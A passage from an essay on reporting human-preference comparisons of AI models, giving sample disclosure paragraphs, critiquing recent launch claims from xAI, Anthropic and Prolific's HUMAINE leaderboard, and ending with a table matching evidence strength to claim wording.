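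> We registered this study before collecting any data. A scored highest of ten variants in a pilot, and we do not count the pilot's votes here. A script drew 618 prompts at random, and we removed 18 with personal data before generating answers. Each model answered every prompt once, and raters saw that answer without the model's name. We replaced 11 of 131 raters under our registered rule and stopped at the planned 1,200 votes. A's win rate against B was 53.5% (95% interval 50.6% to 56.4%), with ties counted as half a win. With the replaced raters included, it was 53.2%. Apart from this study and the pilot, we have not compared A with B or any other rival, using human or AI judges. All votes and secondary results are on the registration page.

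Readers can check most of this against the plan and the votes, but they have to trust the developer about other comparisons.

Mei and colleagues describe their own survey in a one-paragraph sample passage, which they recommend as a minimum template. It covers the coders, their training and their agreement, but not selection. Only the rest of the paper reports that they sampled 356 papers and dropped 72 that did not fit their criteria. The passage also gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, while the methods section gives 81%, so even careful authors should check a summary against the full account.

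The second disclosure is for a developer who has only the pilot, in which variant 7 came first out of ten:

> This result is exploratory. We tested ten variants of A against B on the same 200 prompts, with 200 votes per variant. We report variant 7 because it scored highest, with 57.1% of the votes. The ten scores averaged 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Since we chose variant 7 for its high score, 57.1% probably overstates how often people prefer it. After shrinking its score towards the average, we estimate a win rate of 53.0%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten scores, and it does not correct for luck in the choice of prompts. We have no fresh votes for variant 7 and do not claim that people prefer it to B. The appendix lists all ten scores.

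The estimate uses the correction from the second section, and readers can repeat the calculation using the list of scores. The word "exploratory" and the 53.0% should appear wherever the 57.1% does, including the abstract and any chart. If they appear only in an appendix, most readers will remember only the 57.1%.

Some kinds of selection have no correction formula. If the developer dropped trivial prompts after seeing the votes, it should report the win rates with and without those prompts, and lead with the win rate on the full set.

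A developer might worry that disclosing how many variants it tested will help its rivals. Readers may discount a result labelled "best of ten variants" but accept a rival's unexplained 57%, even though the rival may have tested thirty. Conferences can reduce this penalty by requiring everyone to answer the same questions, with zero as an acceptable answer. ACL Rolling Review recognises that authors fear being open about limitations and tells reviewers not to penalise them for it. Readers of launch posts have no such instructions, but they can treat an unreported number of variants as unknown instead of assuming that only one was tested.

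### Who should report what

Authors may not know how the materials in their study were selected. If a company supplied the outputs, they should say so and ask how many it generated. If the company won't tell them, they should report that too. They should also publish a correction when they find a mistake. Such corrections seem to be rare. Thomson and colleagues learned of only one erratum in the journal TACL between 2013 and 2022 for an error in running an experiment.

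When a model's developer hires an evaluator, the evaluator should report which decisions the developer made. The developer might have picked the rival model, supplied the prompts or seen early results, and readers will trust the study less if it did all three. The evaluator should also disclose whether the developer could have stopped publication. Carro and colleagues suggest that their protocol could supply the requirements for an evaluation contract, which would settle these matters before anyone knows which model won. An evaluator that ran only one study should say that it doesn't know whether the developer commissioned others.

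Leaderboard operators should print the number of private variants beside each score, along with the date and the votes from before and after release.

Only the developer knows about all of its leaderboard tests, its contracts with evaluators and the studies its own staff ran, so it has to supply the complete list of studies, even if other people did all the work. When it quotes a result in a launch post or system card, it should also confirm that customers will get the version that raters judged. Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick left this unclear.

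A launch post has little room for eight disclosures, but it can include the main ones and link to the rest:

> A won 53.5% of 1,200 blind votes against B, counting ties as half (95% interval 50.6% to 56.4%). The raters were 120 chatbot users, and the prompts were everyday requests. We chose A from ten variants in earlier tests and left the votes from those tests out of this result.

### What recent launch claims leave out

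In November 2025, xAI reported that users preferred early versions of its model Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time, according to The Day After AI's *Grok 4.1 Launch*. The comparisons were blind and used live traffic from 1 to 14 November, so the prompts and raters probably resembled real use. But this version of the claim leaves out the number of votes and how ties were treated.

Because xAI refers to "early versions", readers also need to know how many versions it tested, whether 64.78% is the average or the best of them, and whether the released model was among them. The comparison was with xAI's own older model, so the result doesn't show how Grok 4.1 compared with its competitors. The two decimal places suggest more precision than the study can have had, since even a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 23 million votes.

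In June 2026, Anthropic claimed that its scientists, in blinded comparisons, preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Claude Mythos 5 to those from its Opus-class models about 80% of the time, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Experts are the right raters for this task, and 80% is a large margin, but the claim doesn't include the number of votes, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is. With 20 votes, the 95% interval would run from about 56% to 94%, and with 500 it would run from about 76% to 84%.

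It would also help to know whether the scientists saw each model's first hypotheses or a selection of the best, and whether the older models had the same tools. The scientists worked for the developer, and some may have recognised the new model's style despite the blinding. The Decoder also reports that an independent study supported one of the hypotheses. That is better evidence of scientific value than any number of votes, but readers would need to know how many hypotheses researchers had checked.

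*GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, a July 2026 report by the leaderboard's operator, Prolific, contains more of the necessary detail. It describes blind tests of three new OpenAI models by more than 2,000 people in the UK and the US, in nearly 2,900 conversations. The models ranked 27th, 36th and 38th out of 54, all behind three older OpenAI models. The report also states that two of the new models were statistically tied.

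The exact ranks are less certain than the overall pattern. If Prolific divided the conversations evenly, each model had fewer than 1,000, which gives a standard error of about 11 rating points. Prolific also sells access to human raters, so it benefits when their votes reveal something that automatic tests miss. This interest belongs in the disclosure, though it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

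### What a preference result can support

The same OpenAI models were released with strong benchmark results in coding and security. These results are consistent with their low ranks on HUMAINE, because a model can write better code than its predecessor and still be less pleasant to talk to. Someone who wants a programming tool has little reason to care about the HUMAINE ranks.

Full reporting makes a result easier to trust, but it doesn't make the result apply to other people, tasks or qualities. Even if A's developer discloses everything, the 53.5% still describes only how one group of raters answered one question about one set of prompts.

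The raters were adults on Prolific who had recently used a chatbot. Doctors or teenagers might choose differently. The average can also hide disagreement within the group. If half the raters chose A 80% of the time and the other half chose it 27% of the time, A's win rate would still be 53.5%, but "people prefer A" would be wrong for half of them. The developer should report how much the win rate varied between raters.

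The prompts were everyday requests, so model A could still lose on legal contracts or proofs. Raters were asked "Which answer would you rather have received?", which people can answer without checking any facts. A confident answer with a wrong date may therefore win the vote despite being less accurate. The votes also apply only to the model versions that raters saw.

The size of the preference should accompany any claim about it. "People prefer A" fits a win rate of 53.5% as well as one of 90%, and many readers will imagine something closer to the second. Subject to that, A's developer could use the following wording:

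| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Votes from one study, with little or no information about selection | "Raters preferred A in this sample" |
| The best of several variants or analyses, with full disclosure and a corrected estimate | "In exploratory tests, A may have a small advantage over B" |
| A registered study whose 95% interval includes 50% | "We found no clear preference between A and B" |
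| A registered, blind study with randomly drawn prompts and an interval above 50% | "Chatbot users like our raters prefer A's answers to B's on prompts like these" |
| The same result in an independent repeat with new prompts, outputs and raters | "Chatbot users prefer A's answers to B's for everyday requests, and an independent study confirmed this" |
| Similar studies against every leading rival | "Chatbot users prefer A to its leading rivals for everyday requests" |
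| Preference studies plus tests of accuracy, safety and cost for one use | "A is the better model for this use" |
| Wins on all these measures across a wide range of users and uses | "A is the better model" |
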